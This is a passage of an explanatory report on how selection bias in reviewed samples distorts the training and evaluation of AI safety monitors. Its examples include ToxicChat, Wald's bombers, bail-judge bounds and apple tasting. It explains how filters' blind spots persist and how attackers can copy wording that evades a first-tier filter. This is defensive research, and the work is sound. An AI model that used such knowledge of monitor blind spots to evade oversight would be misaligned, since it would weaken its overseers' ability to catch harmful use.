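*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a public dataset of messages to a chatbot and documents unusually well how they were selected. The researchers started with a random sample of opening messages that people sent to the public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, in March and April 2023, then removed non-English and uninformative messages. Four of the researchers labelled 720 messages as a trial and found that about 7% were toxic.

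To reduce the labelling work, Lin and colleagues used Perspective, an older, widely used toxicity classifier trained on comments from sites such as Wikipedia. They counted every message with a Perspective score below about 0.037 as non-toxic without reading it. This screened out 4,668 (61%) of the 7,599 messages in the first stage, and they labelled the other 2,931 by hand. They later labelled another 2,756. The published dataset has 10,166 messages, of which people labelled 5,634. The other 4,532 are labelled non-toxic because Perspective gave them a low score.

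Lin and colleagues tested the screen only in the 720-message trial, where it would have missed one of 48 toxic messages. They considered that acceptable, but they had used the same 720 messages to choose the threshold, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new data.

About 437 of the trial messages fell below the threshold, and one of them was toxic. At that rate, the 4,668 screened-out messages would include about 11 toxic ones. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single miss, and a standard 95% interval runs from almost none to about 60. The whole dataset has roughly 720 messages labelled toxic, so even 60 would be a modest loss.

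The trial provides much less evidence about unusual kinds of toxicity. Lin and colleagues separately labeled jailbreaks, which are messages that try to trick the chatbot into producing toxic text and may look harmless themselves. Jailbreaks make up about 1.8% of the dataset, so the trial probably contained about 13. The screen could lose a sizeable share of the messages that use some rarer trick without any example appearing in the trial.

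Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study the same practice in medicine, where researchers often record patients who never had a test as healthy. They write it as

recorded label = true label × tested,

where each term is 1 or 0. An untested patient gets a 0 whether ill or not. Chang and Wiens propose replacing these zeros with estimated probabilities, but their method learns nothing about kinds of patients who have no chance of a test. ToxicChat's fixed threshold creates exactly that situation for messages with low Perspective scores.

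Existing tools did badly on the messages that people had labelled:

| Tool | Precision | Recall | Recall on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 8.1% |

These results are for the tools of 2023. Perspective caught only 2.7% of toxic messages here, partly because Lin and colleagues used its recommended threshold of 0.7. With the far lower threshold they used for screening, it missed only one in 48.

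Lin and colleagues expected the unread messages to have little or no effect on the evaluation. That is probably right for Perspective. It would have missed any toxic messages among them, so its true recall is 2.7% or slightly lower. But HateBERT flags a lot of harmless text, and its false alarms on the unread messages were not counted, so its precision on all traffic would probably be below 6.3%.

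ToxicChat was still a clear improvement on earlier datasets. A small language model trained on half of it reached a recall of 68.7% on the other half, compared with 37.2% when the same model was trained on six older datasets combined. But both halves of ToxicChat had gone through the same screen, so this comparison cannot show what the screen removed.

### Keyword collections

Before language models were good enough to screen text, researchers often searched social media for words that tend to accompany abuse. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compared six abuse datasets, none of which was a purely random sample. Some began with random posts and added more from likely abusers. In others, the creators chose the topics.

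The most frequently used dataset was a 2016 collection by Waseem and Hovy. It contained 16,165 tweets found with 17 search terms, and 35% of them were abusive. Other researchers had estimated that only 0.1% to 3% of all tweets were abusive. Many of the collected tweets were sexist remarks about women as football commentators. As a result, "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse in the dataset.

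Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were. In the dataset itself, two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and one had written 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising how a few people wrote.

Tests within the dataset did not reveal the problem. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, was 80.5 there but between 53 and 62 on the other five datasets. The two largest datasets were closer to random samples, and classifiers trained on either one scored about 85 on the other.

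These datasets differed in source as well as sampling, since some came from Twitter and others from Facebook or Wikipedia. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore applied both kinds of sampling to the same text. They found the same trend as Wiegand and colleagues, but much weaker, and concluded that the source of the text mattered more than the sampling.

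Their tables only partly support that conclusion. They put the difference between the sampling methods at about 1%, but their reported F1 scores, averaged over abusive and harmless posts, differ by 6.6 points on Wikipedia comments and 2.7 points on news comments. The gap between the two sources was larger, about 16 points for random samples. Because they trained and tested each classifier on data sampled the same way, their experiment measured how hard each sample was to classify. It did not test whether a classifier trained on a keyword sample fails on ordinary traffic, as the football classifier did.

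OpenAI ran into the second problem when it reused academic datasets. Markov and colleagues found through red-teaming that their model gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" sign, probably because many of its hateful examples came from collections of short tweets. OpenAI then adjusted the training data.

### The price of a random sample

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much labelling is needed when tweets are sampled without any targeting. It uses 12 random samples of 20,000 tweets, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, drawn from nearly all the tweets posted on one day in September 2022, about 375 million. Three people labelled every sampled tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful, or about 1,700 out of 240,000, so finding each hateful tweet took more than 400 individual judgements. The Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets.

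On these samples, the hate speech classifiers had an average precision of 9.4%, compared with 40% on academic datasets. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall. Some of the drop is because hateful posts are rarer in these samples.

They also found that classifiers did better where the groups targeted in academic datasets more closely matched those targeted in real tweets, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples. Political hate, for example, was often more common on Twitter than in the datasets, and it was overrepresented among the hate that classifiers missed in 10 of the 12 samples. Performance was not significantly related to the amount of labelled data. Twelve samples are too few to establish the cause, but this is the pattern one would expect if classifiers miss the kinds of hate that dataset builders did not look for.

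Even this sample may be missing some tweets that Twitter had already removed, because it was collected ten minutes after the tweets were posted. Tonneau and colleagues think Twitter removed few in that time.

Some methods are a compromise between keyword search and random sampling. *NaijaHate* (2024) compares a search of Nigerian Twitter using 89 hate-related keywords with a form of active learning that selects the posts a model scores as most likely to be hateful. About 31% of the keyword sample was hateful, against 25% of the active learning sample, but the active learning sample's text was more varied and closer to that of a random sample.

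### Selection in datasets from 2025 and 2026

Language models have largely taken over choosing examples. For *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) collected 43,851 conversations with the companion chatbot Replika that users had posted on Reddit as screenshots. Three language models checked them all, and three more then checked the 8,666 that at least two of the first three had classified as unsafe. The researchers then chose 2,295 conversations that at least four of the six models had classified as unsafe. After they removed unsuitable ones, a trained annotator labelled the remaining 2,123.

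People inspected about 5% of the conversations, and Ren and colleagues report no check on the 35,185 that the first three models set aside. They still say that the mix of categories in the dataset, about 48% of it sexual behaviour, reflects how common each kind of harm naturally is. The selection process gives little support for that claim. Manipulation, for instance, was the category that language models were worst at identifying, so its small share may partly reflect cases they missed.

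The selection also affects the dataset's 465 harmless conversations. At least four of the screening models had called each one unsafe. Ren and colleagues report that one model wrongly flagged 90% of these conversations, and they treat this as a sign of overcautious monitoring. The same model would probably raise far fewer false alarms on ordinary conversations.

Other recent datasets inherit their selection from older ones. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a monitor trained on an existing dataset, WildGuardTrain, with its safe and unsafe labels unchanged. The developers had GPT-4.1 add the type of harm, but only to examples already marked unsafe. This saves money, but the extra step cannot catch unsafe examples that were wrongly marked safe.

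Training data can also pass through more than one earlier dataset before it reaches a monitor. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), part of that monitor's training data comes from Aegis 2.0, which combines several older collections. One of these, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, also enters the training data directly. To know what such a mixture leaves out, a user would have to trace how the examples in each original collection were chosen.

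Researchers also reuse test sets. *GSPR* (2025) evaluates a monitor on the 1,680 texts that OpenAI released with its 2022 paper. OpenAI could not share user data, so those texts come from public web pages and language models. A good score on them is weak evidence that the monitor performs well on real conversations.

### Documentation that lets a later user correct the bias

Wiegand and colleagues could expose the football problem because Waseem and Hovy had carefully documented their search terms. Later users of a dataset need to know at least the source and size of the original pool, the exact selection rule, and whether a person or a rule labeled each example. With this information, a ToxicChat user can drop the messages that nobody read, or label a few hundred of them to test the screen.

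A statistical correction also requires each example's probability of selection, which can be used to weight the example, as Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford propose in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*. For OpenAI's data, that would mean recording the classifier's scores, the size of each pool and the share of texts chosen by each method. Marking the texts chosen at random would be especially valuable, because they could serve as a small unbiased sample on their own.

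It also helps when researchers state what their checks could not detect. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a training corpus in which a classifier scored documents for harm from 0 to 5. The researchers audited only documents that scored 3 or higher, and they state that the audit does not measure harmful documents that scored lower.

In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), two people labelled 2,000 randomly sampled conversations from the gaming platform, and the researchers used these to compare language models and choose one as a monitor. Labelling a random sample avoids the problem when unsafe messages are fairly common, but not when they are as rare as in the invented service.

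## What a filtered sample can and cannot show

A team that lacks the resources to label a large random sample, and relies on escalated exchanges instead, needs to know how well those exchanges represent the rest of the traffic. That depends on what information the filter used and on whether every kind of exchange had some chance of review.

### Why labels are missing

The features of an exchange, *X*, are everything the new monitor takes as input, such as the text. *Y* is 1 if the exchange is harmful and 0 otherwise, and *S* is 1 if the exchange is in the reviewed sample and 0 otherwise. A monitor should estimate P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the probability of harm among all exchanges with features *X*.

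A model trained on the reviewed sample estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *S* = 1) instead, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). This is the probability of harm among exchanges that have those features and also reached review. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *S* = 1) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) × P(*S* = 1 | *X*, *Y* = 1) ÷ P(*S* = 1 | *X*).

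The last two terms compare the chance of review for harmful exchanges with the chance for all exchanges that have the same features. If the chances are equal, they cancel out and the model learns the right probability. Statisticians distinguish three conditions:

| Condition | What the chance of review depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the exchange | Staff draw exchanges by lottery |
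| Missing at random | Only features that the new monitor can read | Staff review half of all long exchanges and a tenth of short ones |
| Missing not at random | Harm itself, even among exchanges with the same features | The filter uses a clue to harm that the new monitor lacks |

The middle condition is the useful one for training. Despite its name, it allows very uneven selection, as long as the new monitor's input includes whatever caused the unevenness.

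A first tier can easily break this condition. Suppose users ask 10,000 questions about a dangerous virus, and the new monitor, which uses only the text, cannot tell them apart. Accounts with earlier safety flags sent 1,000 of the questions, including 200 harmful ones. Other accounts sent 9,000, including 90 harmful ones. The true rate of harm is therefore 2.9%. The first tier uses account history and escalates 80% of the questions from flagged accounts and 10% of the others. Reviewers get 1,700 questions, of which 169 are harmful, so the new monitor learns a rate of 9.9%, more than three times the true one. If it also used account history, it would learn the correct rates, 20% for flagged accounts and 1% for the rest.

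The new monitor can also err in the other direction and underestimate the danger. This can happen when attackers know how to avoid the first tier, because their exchanges may then be less likely to reach review than harmless ones that look the same to the monitor.

Human decisions create the same difficulty. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that the condition may fail when people rely on "soft information", such as unlogged interviews or history. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call labels that are missing not at random notoriously difficult to handle. Handling them typically requires extra information or a model of the selection process, such as the Heckman correction.

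Monitoring teams have an advantage over courts because a company can record every input its filter used and give the same inputs to the next monitor, while a court cannot record everything a judge noticed.

### Reweighting and its limit

Even when labels are missing at random, the reviewed sample contains too many exchanges of some kinds and too few of others. Reweighting corrects this by giving each reviewed exchange a weight of 1/π(*X*), where π(*X*) = P(*S* = 1 | *X*) is the chance that an exchange with features *X* reaches review. An exchange that had a 1 in 10 chance of review counts as ten, because it represents itself and, on average, nine similar exchanges that nobody reviewed.

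To see why this works, take the average of *S* × *Y* ÷ π(*X*) over all exchanges with features *X*, reviewed or not:

average = P(*S* = 1 and *Y* = 1 | *X*) ÷ π(*X*)

= π(*X*) × P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) ÷ π(*X*)

= P(*Y* = 1 | *X*).

The second line relies on labels being missing at random, which makes the probability of "reviewed and harmful" a simple product. The third line cancels π(*X*), which is only possible if π(*X*) is above zero. This requirement, called overlap, means that every kind of exchange must have some chance of review.

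Suppose 100,000 of the invented service's unescalated exchanges score between 0.2 and 0.3, just below the threshold, and the team reviews a random tenth of them. If it finds two harmful exchanges, each represents ten, so the team estimates that there are 20 in this range. The estimate is rough because it rests on only two cases, but the method is unbiased.

Without such a lottery, the service escalates every exchange that scores at least 0.3 and no others, so π(*X*) is 1 at or above that threshold and 0 below it. Every reviewed exchange gets a weight of 1, so reweighting doesn't change the sample. Exchanges that score 0.1 would need a weight of 1/0, which is undefined, and the sample contains none of them.

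This rule meets the missing-at-random condition if the new monitor can read the same inputs as the filter. Those inputs fully determine which exchanges reach review, so whether an exchange is harmful has no further effect on its chance of being reviewed. The only problem is the lack of overlap. A team could overlook it by estimating π(*X*) with a smooth model, which might give an exchange just below the threshold a 5% chance of review when the real chance was zero. The resulting weights would look reasonable, but the answer could still be wrong.

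De-Arteaga and colleagues consider overlap rarely realistic when people decide which cases get an outcome. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so the records cannot show how they would have behaved if released. A model can predict outcomes for such cases only by extrapolating from others. This sometimes works well, as it may have for the two commercial filters in the web security study, but a filtered sample cannot show whether it has.

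The same researchers propose using expert judgement to fill in the missing labels. If a model of past decisions predicts that experts would almost never investigate certain cases, the researchers label those cases negative and reweight the rest. They tried this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, using a cutoff of 5%. In a partly simulated version of the data, where the experts' confident rejections were correct by construction, a model trained only on investigated cases did badly on the rejected ones, and tests on the investigated cases did not reveal this. In the real data, the method made little difference to overall performance, probably because few rejections could be predicted that confidently.

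For monitoring, this would mean labelling low-scoring exchanges harmless, much as ToxicChat's creators did with messages that had low Perspective scores. This shortcut would be sound if the filter were right about those exchanges, but it would turn every confident miss into a false training label. A later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), cautions that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief, which the observed data alone cannot reveal. Agreement from a single filter is even weaker evidence, since a fixed filter always gives the same answer to the same text.

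### How wide the uncertainty is

Without any assumption about the missing labels, a team can still calculate the best and worst cases. At the invented service, reviewers confirm 156 harmful exchanges a day, and 950,000 have no label. If *M* of those are harmful, then

recall = 156 ÷ (156 + *M*).

Recall is 100% if *M* is 0 and 0.016% (156 ÷ 950,156) if all 950,000 are harmful. The data are consistent with every whole number *M* from 0 to 950,000, including the one that gives the true recall of 78%.

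Nobody would believe the lower figure, but ruling it out takes an assumption. One modest assumption is that the filter does at least as well as chance, so that unescalated traffic is no more harmful than escalated traffic. That raises the minimum recall to 5%, which is what the service would get by escalating a random 5% of its traffic. Stronger assumptions narrow the range further:

| Assumed maximum share of harm in unescalated traffic | Most attacks missed per day | Lowest possible recall |
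|---|---|---|
| No limit | 950,000 | 0.016% |
| The same as in escalated traffic (1 in 321) | 2,964 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 62% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 94% |

The maximum is 100% in every row because each assumption allows for a perfect filter. Two people who both think harm is very rare, one estimating 1 in 10,000 and the other 1 in 100,000, can therefore disagree about whether the filter might be missing more than a third of attacks. They could resolve this disagreement only with information about the unescalated traffic.

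Some filters can be compared without knowing what the unescalated traffic contains. Suppose a new filter escalates only 30,000 of the 50,000 exchanges that the old filter escalated, including all 156 harmful ones. The new filter is better because it misses the same attacks and raises 20,000 fewer false alarms.

Liu and colleagues develop a more general version of this reasoning for algorithms that affect two groups of people. They ask whether a replacement could be more accurate for both groups without being less fair. Wherever a label is missing, they assume that the existing algorithm's decision was correct, which favours that algorithm as much as possible. If a replacement still does better, it does better for every possible set of missing labels. However, their result requires some labelled examples of both outcomes for each kind of case, a requirement that a fixed threshold also fails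 to meet.

### What Wald could calculate

There is little historical evidence for the popular story that the statistician Abraham Wald realised, in a flash of insight, that armour belongs where returning bombers have no holes. According to the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the only sources on his work on the bombers are his own memoranda and two short, vague mentions in a colleague's memoir. The memoranda, published decades later as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), contain a calculation that depends on a number monitoring teams lack.

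A simple invented case shows how the calculation works. Suppose 1,000 planes fly out. Of these, 800 return without a hit, 120 return with one hit and 32 with two. The other 48 do not return. Assume that planes without hits always return and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability, *q*. If no hit were ever fatal, 120/*q* planes would have come back with one hit and 32/*q*² with two. Together these must equal the 200 planes that took at least one hit:

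120/*q* + 32/*q*² = 200.

The solution is *q* = 0.8, so each hit has a 20% chance of bringing the plane down.

The next step is to estimate how dangerous a hit is to each part of the plane. With *q* = 0.8, 150 planes would have returned with exactly one hit if hits were harmless. If hits land at random and the engines make up a fifth of the exposed area, about 30 of those planes were hit in an engine. Suppose only 12 of the 120 planes that returned with one hit have engine damage. The chance of surviving an engine hit is then 12 in 30, or 40%, half the average of 80%. Outlook India reports that, in Wald's own figures, the most dangerous hit was a cannon shell to an engine, followed by a hit to the cockpit, and that he assumed the enemy could not aim at particular parts.

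The 200 on the right-hand side comes from knowing how many planes took off. Without that total, the same returning planes would be consistent with many values of *q*. If *q* were 1, no planes would be missing. If *q* were 0.5, the equation would give 368 planes hit, of which 216 were lost. The air force could count its missing planes and assume that enemy fire had brought them down. A monitoring team cannot do the equivalent, because it knows that 950,000 exchanges went unescalated but not how many of them were attacks.

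Wald's assumption about random hits would also be hard to justify in monitoring. Attackers can test different wordings and keep those that get through, so the attacks a filter catches may differ systematically from those it misses. Where the assumptions were reasonable, the method proved useful in later wars. Analysts applied it to data from Korea and Vietnam, according to the Center for Naval Analyses, which published Wald's memoranda.

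### Learning from lenient judges

Bail decisions offer another source of information about missing outcomes because judges differ in whom they release. If one judge detains a defendant, the outcome stays hidden, but another judge might have released the same person.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) introduced a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases by lottery, and two judges each hear 1,000. The strict judge releases 600 defendants, of whom 60 miss their trial. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss theirs. To test an algorithm, researchers start with the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes are known. The algorithm ranks them by risk, and the researchers remove the 300 with the highest predicted risk. That leaves 600, as many as the strict judge released. If 45 of them missed their trial,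 compared with 60 of those the strict judge released, the algorithm's selection was better than the judge's.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this kind of comparison to bail records, and Chen and colleagues summarise the finding as evidence that algorithms can outperform some judges. The method does not require data on what the lenient judge's 100 detainees would have done if released, but without that data it cannot test an algorithm that would release them.

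Differences between judges also narrow the worst-case bounds. The strict judge's cases alone put the share of all defendants who would miss trial if released between 6%, if none of the 400 detainees would miss it, and 46%, if all of them would. The lenient judge's cases give a range of 13.5% to 23.5%. Because the court assigned cases by lottery, both ranges describe the same population, and the true share must lie in both. The lenient judge's range lies entirely within the strict judge's, so the strict judge's cases don't narrow it further.

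A third judge releases 800 defendants but chooses poorly, and 150 of them miss their trial. This judge's range is 15% to 35%. Combining it with the lenient judge's range leaves 15% to 23.5%. Adding the third judge narrows the range, despite that judge detaining more people than the lenient judge, because the two disagree about whom to release.

Chen and colleagues work out this reasoning for any number of judges. The lower bound is the highest of the judges' lower bounds, and the upper bound is the lowest of their upper bounds. They prove that, under their assumptions, no method can narrow the range further with the same data. They assume that judges differ in how readily they release similar defendants, and that the assignment of judges does not depend on anything about the case that is missing from the records. The judge may affect whether an outcome is known but not what that outcome is.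 Nearly every kind of defendant must also have some chance of release.

They also give a formula for an exact answer. For two judges, it divides the difference in known missed trials by the difference in release rates. For the strict and lenient judges, this gives (13.5% − 6%) ÷ (90% − 60%) = 25%, which cannot be right because the maximum is 23.5%.

The formula goes wrong because it applies the risk of the additional 300 defendants, whom only the lenient judge would release, to everyone. It needs an extra condition, which holds if any unrecorded facts that affect how judges differ are unrelated to the outcome. The condition is likely to fail if judges notice real signs of risk that the records omit. Even among defendants whose records look alike, for whom the formula is meant, a strict judge would probably release the safer ones first. Chen and colleagues themselves say the condition may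 often be implausible.

Both approaches were tested on 10,459 approved home loans with known outcomes. The tests simulated ten loan officers, assigned one at random to each case, and hid the outcomes of the loans that the officers refused. A model trained to do well in the worst case allowed by the bounds outperformed ordinary training by the most when the selection bias was strongest. It even did better than the exact formula in simulations that met the formula's extra condition, perhaps because the formula depends on a ratio that is hard to estimate. Reweighting by the recorded features did about as well as no correction, as expected when the selection depends on something unrecorded.

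Economists have also used differences between judges to estimate population averages. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) estimated the average risk of pretrial misconduct for white and Black defendants in New York City, including those whom judges had detained. One way to make such an estimate is to extend the trend across judges to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. In the invented court, 10% of the strict judge's released defendants miss trial, against 15% of the lenient judge's. A straight line through those points reaches 16.7% at a release rate of 100%. This estimate is more precise than the bounds, but it assumes that the trend continues among the defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) later found that correcting for missing outcomes in this way also made an algorithm's predictions more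 accurate.

The paper by Liu and colleagues examines what can be learned without several judges. It identifies a case where the missing-at-random condition certainly holds, in which a known formula based on recorded features sets the chance of each decision and a random draw then makes it. Overlap is a separate condition that holds only if the formula never gives a chance of exactly 0 or 1. When both conditions hold, reweighting gives an exact answer and the bounds are unnecessary. Courts cannot easily randomize bail decisions, but a monitoring team can randomly select exchanges for review without changing what happens to the user.

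### Varied thresholds and filters in monitoring

In monitoring, an item's label is revealed when the item is escalated, so the filter that escalates the most corresponds to the lenient judge. Contraction then lets a team test a filter that escalates less. Because the invented service has labels for everything above 0.3, it can count exactly how many of its 156 attacks it would lose by raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5, but it can't calculate what it would gain by lowering the threshold to 0.2.

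The service could randomly assign each account to a filter threshold of 0.3 or 0.2. Random assignment by computer would meet the independence requirement better than the way most courts assign cases to judges. Assigning whole accounts rather than individual requests matters because a user whose first request is blocked may write the next one differently.

Suppose the lower threshold catches 20 more attacks per million exchanges, the number estimated earlier for scores between 0.2 and 0.3. The service now knows of 176 attacks, and the original threshold catches 156 of them. Apart from sampling error, the original threshold's recall therefore cannot be above 89%, whereas previously it could have been 100%. This is useful evidence that the filter misses some attacks, but the lowest possible recall rises only from 0.016% to 0.018%, because 850,000 exchanges are still unlabelled.

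A second threshold on the same score is like the strict judge in the bail example. Everything above 0.3 is also above 0.2, so only the lower threshold affects the bounds. Attacks with very low scores, like many of the unfamiliar ones in the web security study, fall below both thresholds.

Two filters of different kinds are more promising because they can flag different exchanges, much as the lenient judge and the third judge make different decisions. A defendant normally gets one judge, but a company can run both filters on every exchange and review whatever either one flags. OpenAI's combination of a topic filter with activation classifiers already works roughly like this. Each filter may catch attacks that the other missed, and those misses limit how good the other filter can be, but attacks that both miss remain unlabelled.

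Existing differences between thresholds are harder to use. OpenAI's thresholds vary by product, for instance, but customers choose their products, and a company using a coding tool sends different requests from a student using ChatGPT. Comparing the weeks before and after a threshold change has a similar weakness, since attackers and ordinary users may also have changed their behaviour.

Varying the human reviewers does even less for recall if they all work from the same queue, because none of them can label an exchange that never reaches it. Giving an exchange to several people can expose mistakes in its label, and differences in how readily analysts open an investigation could reveal something about accounts near the limit for review. But to meet the overlap condition, the service would have to give even an exchange that scores 0.01 a known chance of review.

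## How a missed kind of attack stays missed through retraining

Retraining could in principle repair a filter's blind spots. At the invented service, a few exchanges of kind B, the unfamiliar attacks, do reach review, and the next filter might learn from them. But each filter also selects the examples that its successor will learn from. The loop has six steps:

1. The first tier scores every exchange.
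2. It escalates those that score at or above the threshold.
3. A stronger monitor or a person labels the escalated exchanges.
4. Engineers train a new first tier on these labels.
5. They reset the threshold so that the new filter escalates about as much traffic as the reviewers can handle.
6. The new filter replaces the old one, and the loop starts again.

An exchange that scores too low in the second step contributes nothing to the fourth.

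### Three rounds of retraining

The invented service faces 160 attacks of kind A and 40 of kind B a day. Its first tier escalates 152 of the A attacks and 4 of the B attacks. We assume the engineers retrain the filter once a month, they test each new filter on the previous filter's reviewed sample, and every new filter still catches 152 attacks of kind A a day.

In the bad case, four examples a day are too few to learn from, and the new filter misses all of kind B. It still catches 152 of the 156 confirmed attacks in the test, or 97.4%. Its true recall is 152 out of 200, or 76%, slightly worse than the old filter's 78%. The next reviewed sample then contains no examples of kind B, so another filter that misses only kind B scores 100% on it.

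In the good case, each confirmed example of kind B allows the next filter to catch two.

| Retraining | B lost: caught per day | B lost: test score | B lost: true recall | B recovered: caught per day | B recovered: test score | B recovered: true recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | – | 78% | 4 | – | 78% |
| First | 0 | 97.4% | 76% | 8 | 100% | 80% |
| Second | 0 | 100% | 76% | 16 | 100% | 84% |
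| Third | 0 | 100% | 76% | 32 | 100% | 92% |

After the second retraining, the test scores no longer distinguish the two cases, although one filter is improving quickly and the other is stuck.

More generally, if each example of kind B leads the next filter to catch *R* examples, the filter catches 4 × *R*ⁿ a day after *n* rounds. This number shrinks if *R* is below 1, and if *R* is above 1 it grows until the filter catches nearly all of kind B. An epidemic likewise shrinks or grows depending on how many people each patient infects.

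*R* may well be above 1 for many attacks. A month of review yields 120 examples of kind B, which is plenty to learn from if they resemble one another and little harmless traffic resembles them. The model might still learn to escalate kind B even if many of the labels were wrong. If the engineers added all unescalated traffic to the training data as "harmless", 36 of the 40 daily exchanges of kind B would get the wrong label. A model that could distinguish kind B from other traffic would still estimate its chance of harm at 10%, about thirty times the average for escalated traffic, and would escalate every exchange of kind B.

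The problem arises when kind B looks like ordinary traffic. Suppose 10,000 harmless exchanges a day look much the same to the filter as the 40 attacks of kind B. With correct labels, the harm rate in this group would be 40 in 10,040, or 0.4%. That is above the 0.3% average for escalated traffic, so the whole group would be worth escalating. With only four of the 40 labelled as harmful, the estimated rate drops to 0.04%, and the group falls far down the queue.

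Keeping old data helps only a little. If the filter stops catching kind B after the first month, the 120 examples from that month remain in the training set. But after three months the set also contains 13,680 examples of kind A, so kind B's share of the confirmed attacks has fallen from 2.6% to 0.9%.

### Apple tasting

Computer scientists call this kind of learning "apple tasting". In the standard model, a learner judges one example after another and always finds out the right answer. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long changed this model in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. In their variant, as *Apple tasting* (2000) defines it, the learner gets feedback only on the examples it accepts.

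*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner who gets a series of apples, some rotten, and must taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner never finds out whether a discarded apple was good. For a monitoring team, escalating an exchange corresponds to tasting an apple, and a harmful exchange corresponds to a good apple because the team does not want to discard it.

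Raman and colleagues give an example in which exactly one item in an endless list is positive, and the learner doesn't know which. With full feedback, the learner can call everything negative until someone corrects it, so it makes at most one mistake. Under apple tasting, the same learner never gets the correction and repeats its mistake every time the item comes up. If instead every item but one is positive, the learner can call everything positive until it reaches the exception, and one-sided feedback does no harm. A monitor's situation is closer to the first, because nearly all traffic is harmless.

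The solution is to taste some apples that look rotten. Helmbold and colleagues found a way to convert a learner designed for full feedback into one that works with one-sided feedback. If the original makes at most *M*₊ false alarms and *M*₋ misses, the converted learner's average number of mistakes over *T* examples is at most

*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋).

The second term comes from a trade-off. Suppose the learner has probability *p* of tasting each apple it would otherwise discard. This wastes about *pT* tastes. The learner also makes about 1/*p* misses before a taste reveals each of the *M*₋ lessons, which adds *M*₋/*p* mistakes. The sum *pT* + *M*₋/*p* is smallest when *p* = √(*M*₋/*T*), where it equals 2√(*T* × *M*₋). For a million exchanges and a learner that would make 100 false alarms and 4 misses with full feedback, *p* is 0.2% and the limit is 4,100 mistakes, compared with 104 with full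 feedback.

The formula assumes the worst case, in which an opponent picks the hardest possible sequence, and it counts a wasted check and a missed attack as equally bad. A monitoring team would care more about the missed attack, so it should check more often than the formula implies.

When some rule available to the learner labels everything correctly, the number of mistakes with full feedback either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to *T*. Raman and colleagues prove that, under the same assumption, apple tasting adds a third possibility, growth in proportion to √*T*. When labels can be wrong, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best available rule also grows at roughly √*T*.

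The number of mistakes has a fixed limit if the learner has only a finite list of candidate rules. If a service had only 50 kinds of exchange and one of them was harmful, it could escalate each kind once and make at most 49 mistakes. Requests in ordinary language can't be listed this way, because users can always phrase a request in a new way.

*Deterministic Apple Tasting* presents a learner that makes no random choices. Its number of mistakes grows only slightly faster than √*T*, but it must still accept some doubtful examples to learn. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that chooses which example from a fixed set to judge next, as a team with a month of stored traffic could.

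*Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) examines problems such as spam filtering when users never check the mail that the filter marked as spam. One-sided feedback can make a perceptron, a simple classifier that is updated only when a mistake is found, perform very badly. In monitoring, the only mistakes that come to light are false alarms, so every correction makes the classifier flag less.

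The apple-tasting conversion fixes this, but the study found that it can lead to more label requests than necessary. Margin-based learners did better without the conversion, even when one class was rare. These classifiers also update after narrowly correct decisions, so a confirmed attack that barely reached the threshold can raise later scores. However, an attack that scores far below the threshold still doesn't change them.

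### When attackers react

A filter can also change the traffic it checks, because attackers may copy whatever wording gets through. Suppose half of the kind A attacks at the invented service switch to kind B, leaving 80 attacks of kind A and 120 of kind B. If the service still catches 95% of kind A and 10% of kind B, it catches 88 of the 200, and its recall falls from 78% to 44%. The team sees only that confirmed attacks have dropped from 156 a day to 88, which it could easily mistake for an improvement.

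Researchers use the term performative prediction for models that change what they predict. Earlier work showed that repeated retraining can settle on a stable model, one that is the best choice for the data its own use produces. This requires that people react only mildly to changes in the model and that the developer sees every outcome. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) drop the second condition and assume that the developer sees outcomes only for cases that score at or above a threshold. They prove that one round of retraining on those cases can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of permitted models allows, even if nobody reacts to the model.

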